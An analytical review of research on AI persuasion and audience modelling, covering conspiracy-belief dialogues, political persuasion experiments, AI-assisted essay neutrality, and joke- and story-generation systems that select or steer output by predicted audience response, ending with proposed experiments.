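The best evidence that models can change minds comes from conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had their answers and instructions to change their minds. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

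The conversations averaged about eight minutes. They reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 17 points more than the control conversations did, or roughly 20% of the starting level. About a quarter of the participants who discussed their theory no longer leaned towards believing it. The effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

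Costello and colleagues thought earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had often failed because they didn't address each believer's own evidence. One person who doubts the official account of the September 11 attacks might argue that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. Another might point to the collapse of a third tower that no plane hit. A reply about the third tower wouldn't address the first person's argument. That person needs to learn that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts.

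We can't tell from the study how much the tailoring contributed, because no group received equally good evidence without it. The result is therefore weaker support than it looks for the idea that a writer needs a model of the reader. In a later study, *Just the facts*, the same researchers varied the model's instructions to find out what made the conversations work. The effect largely disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence, but survived other changes to its approach. It remained unclear whether the facts had to be chosen for a particular person.

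### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared the possible causes directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position. The experiments covered 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. These were the main effects:

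| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasiveness | +2.32 points |
| Personalising the conversation | +0.43 points |
| GPT-4o in conversation instead of a single written message | +2.94 points (41%) |
| GPT-4.5 in conversation instead of a single written message | +3.60 points (52%) |

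Model scale helped, but post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that a developer would need over a hundred times the computing power to get the same gain from scale alone.

The most effective instruction tested was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made the model 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. Information density also explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between models. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation across all conditions.

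Conversations with more claims also contained more false ones. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, but almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The effects faded faster than those of the conversations about conspiracy theories, with between 36% and 42% of the original change remaining after a month.

### How much does it help to know the reader?

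Personalisation added less than half a point, while conversations with the strongest models typically moved opinions by about ten points. The researchers personalised conversations using what participants had told them about themselves and their views, sometimes in the model's instructions and sometimes in its training. If a model of the audience means a set of facts about an individual reader, a language model needs hardly any such facts to be politically persuasive.

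This counts against a strong reading of step 2, in which a writer must represent the beliefs of the particular reader, but not against the weaker reading, in which the process as a whole must use information about readers. At each turn, the chatbot wrote a dozen or more candidate replies, and the selecting model chose the one with the highest predicted effect (best-of-N selection). That model had learned from earlier conversations which messages tended to change people's opinions. It was an implicit audience model of a typical British participant, and it helped about five times as much as personalisation.

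Supporters of audience models can also reply that a conversation itself gives the model information about the reader. Someone who thinks a carbon tax would hurt the poor will probably say so in the first message, and the model can answer that objection without a profile. Both the personalised and the ordinary conversations had this advantage, so the 0.43 points measure only what advance information adds to what participants say as they talk. In the conversations about conspiracy theories, believers similarly supplied their own evidence at the start.

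GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, so a message the reader couldn't reply to still had about 71% of the conversation's effect. For GPT-4.5, the figure was about 66%. Hearing from the reader may explain less than the remaining third or so, because some of that difference probably came from the extra time and facts in a conversation.

These figures are encouraging for a model that writes essays, because an essayist has only the written message. But political persuasion might need less knowledge of the reader than insight does. A model that mentions 20 facts can move opinion if only a few of them are new to each person, without knowing which ones. This is another form of selection, except that the reader has to do the sorting. Participants in an experiment are paid to read to the end, while someone with a magazine can stop after the third fact they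 already knew.

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants started with an opinion on a named issue, and the researchers told the model which way to shift that opinion. Slater and colleagues also told models which belief to produce in their simulated characters. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether a model can find a mistake that a reader hasn't noticed, which is a different task.

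### Essays that take no side

Persuasion experiments show what models do when told to argue, but models may weaken the argument when they help someone write an ordinary essay. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and gave the other 45 no access to a language model. Of the 55, 12 refused to use it to produce their essay, 16 used it only lightly, and 27 relied on it heavily.

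GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The heavy users chose how much to use the model, so the comparison isn't randomised. People with no firm opinion might have been more likely both to write a neutral essay and to have the model write it. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

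In a second part of the study, people had no choice about how to use the model. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, with an expert's comments on each draft. The students had revised their own essays, and three newer models revised the same drafts using the same comments. The models changed the wording far more than the students had, and they moved the essays' meaning in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

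In one draft, a student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit made the text smoother but less logical, because it said that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits and still concluded that America wasn't ready. Across the set, the models tended to make essays more favourable to self-driving cars, so they don't always make writing more neutral.

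In the money experiment, essays written with heavy use of a model also had about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. People who wrote without a model more often drew on their own experience. That could matter for insight, because a writer's experience is one of the few things a stranger won't already know. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without a model.

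An essay can give readers insight without taking a side, for example by showing that "happiness" means two different things in the debate about money. But merely listing points on both sides gives readers little reason to revise what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues' results show that models can argue forcefully, so the neutrality in these essays looks more like a habit, or a response to vague requests, than a limit on what models can do.

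### Testing insight directly

Persuading somebody means moving their opinion in a chosen direction, but a reader can gain insight without changing their opinion. Suppose a woman supports a charge for driving into the city centre because she dislikes cars. She then reads an essay explaining that building new roads often fails to reduce traffic because they attract new drivers. She supports the charge as much as before, so a persuasion experiment would record no effect, but she now understands something about traffic that she didn't expect.

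False claims can also persuade people, just as the one about births could have misled Ana. The eight-minute conversations about conspiracy theories and the most persuasive political conversations both moved beliefs by about 16 or 17 points. Almost all of the models' claims in the conspiracy conversations were accurate, but nearly a third of their claims in the political ones were wrong.

A direct test of insight would have to measure understanding as well as agreement:

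1. Before reading, people answer a question, say how confident they are and explain their reasoning.
2. The researchers randomly give each person a full essay, only its conclusion, or an unrelated text of similar length.
3. Afterwards, people say whether the main point was unexpected and try to apply it to a problem that the essay didn't mention.
4. A few weeks later, they read a fact-check and the best objections, then say whether they still think their change of mind was justified.

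The birthday puzzle shows how the third step could work. An essay might explain that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not because they form 253 pairs. The researchers could then ask readers how many people would be needed on a planet with a 669-day year. The answer is 31, which makes 465 pairs. A reader who had only memorised the number 23 might increase it in proportion to the length of the year and answer 42, while one who had understood why pairs matter would see that the number of people needed grows more slowly than the number of days.

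Comparing people who read the full essay with people who saw only its conclusion would separate understanding from trust. If both groups became equally confident that 23 people were enough, but only those who read the essay did better on the new problem, the explanation would have taught them something that the conclusion did not. To test whether knowledge of the reader matters, the researchers could give a model each person's mistakes, have it write an essay for that person, and then give half of the people an essay written for someone else. People who received their own essay should do better on the new problem, and the size of the difference would show how much an accurate picture of the reader helps.

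## Does giving a model an explicit picture of its audience help?

Some systems for writing jokes and stories use a separate model of the audience to choose between finished drafts. Others use one to set the response the writer should aim for. The obvious way to test either approach is to run the same system with and without its audience model, but developers often compare their system with something quite different.

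### Choosing one joke out of fifty

MWAHAHA (2025) was a joke-writing contest at SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language-processing programs. Each joke had to either contain two given words that rarely occur together or relate to a given news headline, which made it hard to reuse an old joke. People then picked the funnier of two systems' jokes for the same prompt.

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe a system that ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. They argue that language models can already write plenty of plausible jokes, and that the hard part is knowing which one an audience will like. Their system relies on selection more than foresight, much as folk jokes do, but with a program in place of the listeners who laugh:

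1. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 list associations with the prompt, refine them and combine them into 50 candidate jokes.
2. The system discards jokes that break the contest's rules and keeps only one from each group of near-duplicates.
3. A language model compares pairs of the remaining jokes on 17 features, such as dark humour, wordplay and a clear punchline.
4. A regression uses these comparisons to predict which joke in each pair people would prefer.
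5. The system combines the predictions into a ranking and submits the winner.

To find the features, the researchers had a language model describe how the two jokes in each training pair differed. They grouped several thousand of these descriptions by meaning and reduced them to 17 features. In one pair, the first joke is about someone who claims to know all the digits of pi but always forgets the order, and the second is about a friend whose fear of pi is irrational. The language model rated the first much higher for subverting expectations and the second much higher for wordplay.

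The regression learned how much each feature matters from people's choices in three datasets. One used votes on Reddit, and another used ratings from people recruited through the data-labelling company Scale AI. The third came from Humor Arena, the researchers' own website, where visitors made 2,543 comparisons between jokes written by models. These are the percentages of pairs for which each method picked the joke that people preferred:

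| Method | Reddit | Scale AI | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, comparing two jokes | 83 | 64 | 77 |
| Trained model, scoring each joke separately | 63 | 58 | 45 |
| Language model, asked which joke is better | 41 | 32 | 37 |

The untrained judge in the last row did worse than chance, and Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain why. If it chose a joke every time, reversing its answers would give 59%, 68% and 63%, and the 68% would beat the trained model on the Scale AI data. It would be surprising if the judge really tended to pick the wrong joke, since other language models have done better than chance at ranking captions and short jokes. The judge may instead have called some ties, which the researchers may have counted as mistakes. A judge that called a tie 36% of the time and otherwise guessed would score 32%. Until someone explains these scores, it is safer to compare the trained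 model with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What happens with a different crowd

The trained models generally did much worse on datasets they hadn't learned from. The one trained on Reddit votes scored 52% on the Scale AI data and 51% on Humor Arena, hardly better than guessing. The one trained on Humor Arena scored 61% on both of the others. The one trained on Scale AI data scored 66% on Humor Arena and 72% on Reddit, both higher than its 64% on its own data, so the Scale AI ratings may be harder to predict.

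The datasets contain different kinds of joke as well as different people's choices, so these results don't show how much of the drop comes from differences in taste. Whatever the cause, it greatly reduces the value of selection. Suppose that the funniness of 50 jokes follows a bell curve. The funniest will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. If a selector's scores also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ with funniness, then

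Accuracy on pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Average gain from selection = 2.25ρ standard deviations

| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with funniness (ρ) | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| 61% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 51% | 0.03 | 0.07 |

On these assumptions, a selector that is correct on 77% of pairs gets three-quarters of the possible benefit. At 61% it gets a third, and at 51% it does little better than picking a joke at random.

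### A crowded first place

Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to tune their selector on votes from the contest's trial phase, but the organisers' procedure didn't allow it, so they used the preferences of Humor Arena's visitors instead. According to MWAHAHA's results page, the contest's judges were internet volunteers and paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific, so the selector had to predict the preferences of a group whose votes hadn't been used to tune it. For Spanish and Chinese, the system used the same 17 features and had the models write directly in those languages.

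The victory is also less impressive because a simple system that the organisers entered for comparison, using basic prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, tied for first place in every part of the contest, as Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*. The organisers gave systems the same rank when the votes couldn't reliably separate them. Most of the elaborate systems that outscored the organisers' system did so only marginally. In *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), an exchange on the contest's mailing list, Castro told one team that it shared first place with eight other systems, including the organisers' own.

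The results also don't show what the selector contributed, because Tikhonov and Ivanov didn't enter a version that picked one of its 50 jokes at random. Their system may have done well because it used three strong models or worked from lists of associations. The selector may also have helped a lot while another part of the system held it back.

### A fan and a critic

A selector trained on a crowd's average preference favours jokes that most people like. In *The Parallax View* (2026), Veale instead looks for jokes that divide an audience. He argues that comedians often play one part of an audience against another, and that a joke that draws different reactions probably makes a point.

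His system has GPT-4.1 write jokes about a topic, such as a celebrity or a company, by finding a way to undermine its public image. The same model then rates how offensive each joke would be to an ardent supporter of the topic and, in a separate prompt, to a critic. Each rating is from 0 to 100, and

Parallax = offensiveness to a supporter − offensiveness to a critic

The system normally keeps a joke if its parallax is at least 20. One of its jokes calls a trip to IKEA "a great family activity". The ending "if you want to leave with new enemies" has a parallax of 8, while "if you want to watch your parents get divorced" has a parallax of 23.

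Veale uses offensiveness because language models are poor judges of funniness. They tend to overrate jokes and even give high scores to plain definitions phrased as jokes. Developers have trained them extensively to avoid causing offence, so he expects them to be better at predicting offence.

To collect ten jokes on each of 100 topics, the system had to write 2,034 jokes with a starting threshold of 15 and 2,658 with a starting threshold of 20. It kept 49% and 37% of them. The share fell to 35% at a starting threshold of 25, 29% at 30 and 24% at 35. These figures overstate how many jokes met the starting threshold, because the system lowers the threshold by a tenth after each batch that fails to produce enough jokes. When the threshold started at 35, it had fallen to 24 on average by the tenth joke. String theory, which has few ardent fans or fierce critics, needed 111 attempts.

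The yields measure how readily GPT-4.1 writes jokes that it rates as divisive, not whether anyone laughs. Veale says he has yet to test his central hypothesis. A joke could upset a celebrity's fans without amusing the critics, and a joke with a parallax of 20 could score 90 for fans and 70 for critics, which would probably offend both. But the system estimates how the same words would affect people with different attitudes, which a single score for funniness can't capture. Veale has assembled 5,000 pairs of jokes with the same set-up, in which one punchline passes the threshold and the other doesn't. Researchers could show these pairs to real fans and critics.

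### Writing towards a response

The systems of Veale and of Tikhonov and Ivanov use their audience models only after the jokes exist. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (November 2026) describes a system that predicts the reader's response before writing each segment of a story or stand-up routine. It uses three language models:

1. A steering model reads the text so far and predicts how funny or suspenseful the next segment should be, from 0 to 100. This is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers trained on responses to human stories and routines.
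2. A writer, either GPT-5.5 or another copy of the Qwen model, writes six versions of the next segment, aiming for the predicted response.
3. A measuring model, GPT-5.4-mini, estimates how a reader would respond to each version. The system keeps the version closest to the prediction and moves on to the next segment.

Let h be the planned response, x the new segment and r the measured response. If "past" stands for the text so far and the responses to it, one step of the process has the probability

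p(h, x, r | past) = q_S(h | past) × q_W(x | past, h) × q_M(r | past, x)

The three factors belong to the steering model, the writer and the measuring model. Separating them means the steering model only has to learn the rhythm of responses, not how to write. It also doesn't need retraining when a better writer replaces the old one.

A stand-up routine shows why rhythm matters. Comedians alternate between set-ups and punchlines, but without steering, the Qwen writer put a punchline in almost every segment. The researchers therefore didn't try to make each segment as funny as possible. They gave the system the opening of a real routine or story, had it write ten continuations, and found the one whose scores were closest to those of the original. The error is the average difference in points:

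| Writer and type of response | Ordinary prompt | Predicted response used only to choose versions | Also given to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, humour | 14.94 | 11.52 | 9.73 |
| GPT-5.5, suspense | 7.32 | 6.51 | 6.14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, humour | 8.97 | 7.30 | 6.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, suspense | 8.29 | 7.40 | 7.32 |

The full system reduced the error by 12% to 35% compared with an ordinary prompt. Using the prediction to choose between versions accounted for most of the improvement in every case, from 66% when GPT-5.5 wrote comedy to 92% when Qwen wrote suspense. Also giving the writer the target made a statistically clear difference to the error only when GPT-5.5 wrote comedy. This resembles the finding that some models can't make good use of accurate information about an opponent, although here the stronger writer benefited more.

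### Cheaper ways to get the same effect

The researchers also tried methods that don't need a separate model of the reader. Prompting GPT-5.5 to let the humour rise and fall naturally produced a slightly higher error than an ordinary prompt (15.30 against 14.94), as did adding a complete human routine as an example (15.08).

Letting the writer reason first made little difference to GPT-5.5. It reduced Qwen's error for humour from 8.97 to 7.62, but Qwen then used about 51 times as many tokens and still did worse than the full system. In published examples of Qwen's reasoning about suspense stories, much of the text is about counting words and checking the output format, and little is about the reader.

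Training the writer directly on human stories and routines sometimes matched the rhythm about as well, but it reduced coherence by up to 30% and carried over subject matter from the training data. For a children's routine about the lion and the mouse, a writer trained on adult stand-up produced a line advising anyone in a bad situation to get a good lawyer, while the steered system produced one about getting stuck in a sleeping bag and looking like "a wiggly marshmallow". This is only one example, but it suggests an advantage of keeping the rhythm of a performance separate from its content.

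In the main tests, however, the picture of the reader is just a number for humour or suspense, with nothing about what the reader knows or believes. A further demonstration comes closer to including this by predicting which questions a reader will have. In a story set on a crowded bus, a girl offers her seat to a woman with a baby. Without steering, GPT-5.5 had the woman sit down at once, while the human author and the steered system left readers wondering whether she would accept. For an essay, the system would also have to work out which questions the reader had before starting to read.

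### Six comic characters and one judge

The word "persona" can make a system seem to have an audience model when it doesn't. To train the small comedy model that came third in their joke tournament, Ajayi and Mitra (2026, *HumorGen*) had two larger models write jokes as six personas, including a neurotic, a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the 24 jokes for each prompt, and the small model learned from the top ten.

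The characters represent ways of being funny, not kinds of reader. The only picture of an audience is implicit in Llama's rankings, and further training on those rankings made no clear difference. This is therefore weak evidence that explicit audience modelling made the small model good at comedy.

### When a language model plays the reader

All four systems rely on a language model to judge jokes or predict responses. Such a model gets much of its information about readers from predicting text and some from the raters who shaped its post-training. It may also have acquired those raters' preference for typical answers.

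The contrast between making models larger and giving them an explicit picture of the audience isn't sharp. A larger network may learn more about readers, and an explicit step may then get it to use what it has learned, as when researchers reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Mary couldn't see the mouldy crisps. If so, the benefits of an audience model would show that ordinary prompting leaves some of this knowledge unused, not that text prediction fails to teach it.

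An explicit audience model can also supply information that the language model lacks. Tikhonov and Ivanov's regression adds at most 17 weights, very few compared with a language model's billions of parameters, but those weights come from people's choices. A language model may recognise dark humour without knowing how much a particular audience enjoys it, and one weight could supply that information.

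*Steering Readerly Dynamics* compares special training with general ability more directly. The researchers tested how well different methods predicted the suspense score of the next segment of a human-written story, taking the best of ten guesses. The steering model was off by an average of 2.49 points. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model in general, was off by 7.06 when simply prompted for a prediction. That was worse than the 4.76 for a method that ignored the story and added a typical change, chosen at random, to the current score.

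This result is weaker evidence for explicit training than it looks, because GPT-5.4-mini supplied the "correct" scores. The steering model had learned from thousands of GPT-5.4-mini's ratings, so it may have picked up that model's habits as well as those of readers. Taking the best of ten guesses also favours methods whose guesses vary widely. A small network given only the earlier scores, with none of the text, was off by just 3.01 points, so much of the task evidently consists of learning how scores rise and fall.

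The same dependence on machine readers makes the systems' results hard to interpret. In the calculation about 50 jokes, a selector with 61% accuracy picks a joke 0.76 standard deviations better than average. But if the selector also grades the result, its own scores will place the winner 2.25 standard deviations above average whatever its accuracy, so a selector whose scores are unrelated to people's judgements would look as successful as a perfect one.

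GPT-5.4-mini both chose between the versions and measured the final error, so the 12% to 35% improvement may partly reflect its biases. To check its judgement, the researchers showed people a human continuation and two generated ones, and asked which generated one better matched the human version's humour or suspense. The majority agreed with GPT-5.4-mini in 82.5% of comparisons for suspense and 72.2% for humour, but the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 20 points. When GPT-5.4-mini's scores for two moments in a story were less than 10 points apart, people often disagreed about which was funnier or more suspenseful. Even the largest improvement in the main results averaged only about 5 points. Averaging over hundreds of texts evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct for any consistent difference between GPT-5.4-mini's judgements and people's.

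Ajayi and Mitra's judge, Llama, has a weaker record. It both ranked the training jokes and scored the finished model, though a second judge ranked the models similarly. Llama agreed with the consensus of three people on 58.3% of 60 test pairs of jokes. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight.

Other results also suggest that machine readers can mislead a system. Veale describes an experiment by Morain and Ventura (2025) in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised its prompts for writing jokes, using its own ratings of the results. People preferred the jokes from basic prompts written by humans. *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) reports that an entrant called insa_abbas won the English part of the contest's trial phase with a rating of 1,282, compared with 1,096 for the organisers' system. When Ajayi and Mitra used Llama as the judge, a model apparently from the same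 entrant finished 12th of 15. The prompts were different and the model may not have been the version in the trial, so the two results may not conflict.

Some developers go further and train the selector on artificial reactions. *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell, 2026) describes a contest entry in which a small model trained on synthetic ratings assessed the jokes. Such a selector can't learn anything about people that the source of the ratings didn't already contain.

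### An experiment with two audiences

None of these four projects had two groups of people with different backgrounds judge the same jokes. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a system has learned what suits a particular audience or has learned to write better jokes for everyone.

The groups could again be nurses and chess players, as in the proposed test of pretrained models. Half the prompts should be set in hospitals and half at chess tournaments, and the system should write jokes for both groups about every prompt. Otherwise it could succeed just by mentioning bandages to nurses and bishops to chess players. Many nurses know the superstition that calling a ward "quiet" brings on a terrible shift, so a joke for them can rely on it. A joke for chess players about the same ward has to explain the superstition in the set-up or use something else.

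The same generator would write equally many candidates in every version of the system:

- No audience information: the generator receives only the prompt, and a selector trained on the general public's choices picks the joke.
- A description: the generator and the selector also receive a sentence saying who the joke is for.
- Learned preferences: the generator receives only the prompt, but the selector has learned from the choices of other nurses or other chess players.

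New members of both groups would then rate all the chosen jokes without knowing whom each joke was for. Let N_n be the nurses' average rating of jokes meant for nurses, and N_c their rating of jokes meant for chess players. C_n and C_c are the chess players' ratings of the same two sets. Then

Targeting effect = ½ [(N_n − N_c) + (C_c − C_n)]

If nurses rate the jokes written for them 2.4 and those written for chess players 1.8, while chess players rate the jokes written for them 2.3 and those written for nurses 1.9, the effect is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5 points. If the jokes for nurses are just better and both groups prefer them by 0.6, the differences cancel and the effect is zero.

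The version without audience information is still necessary, because a system could tailor its jokes successfully and make them worse overall. It might fill the nurses' jokes with hospital slang, so that nurses like them better than chess players do but still prefer the untailored ones. The researchers would also need many prompts, since one exceptional joke could decide the result of a small test.

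If a one-sentence description produces a large targeting effect, the model had already learned a lot about nurses and chess players and only lacked information about who was reading. If only the selector trained on each group's choices produces that effect, the missing knowledge had to come from people. If neither does, the generator may never have produced a joke that depends on what one group knows, so the selector had none to choose. Researchers could check this by having nurses read all the candidate jokes.

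Personalisation added little to persuasion in political conversations, but a description of the audience might matter more for printed jokes, because the reader can't reply. Repeating the experiment with a small generator and a large one would also test the effect of scale. If the larger model gained more from the description and less from the learned preferences, text prediction would be giving it knowledge of the audience that smaller models have to get from people's choices.
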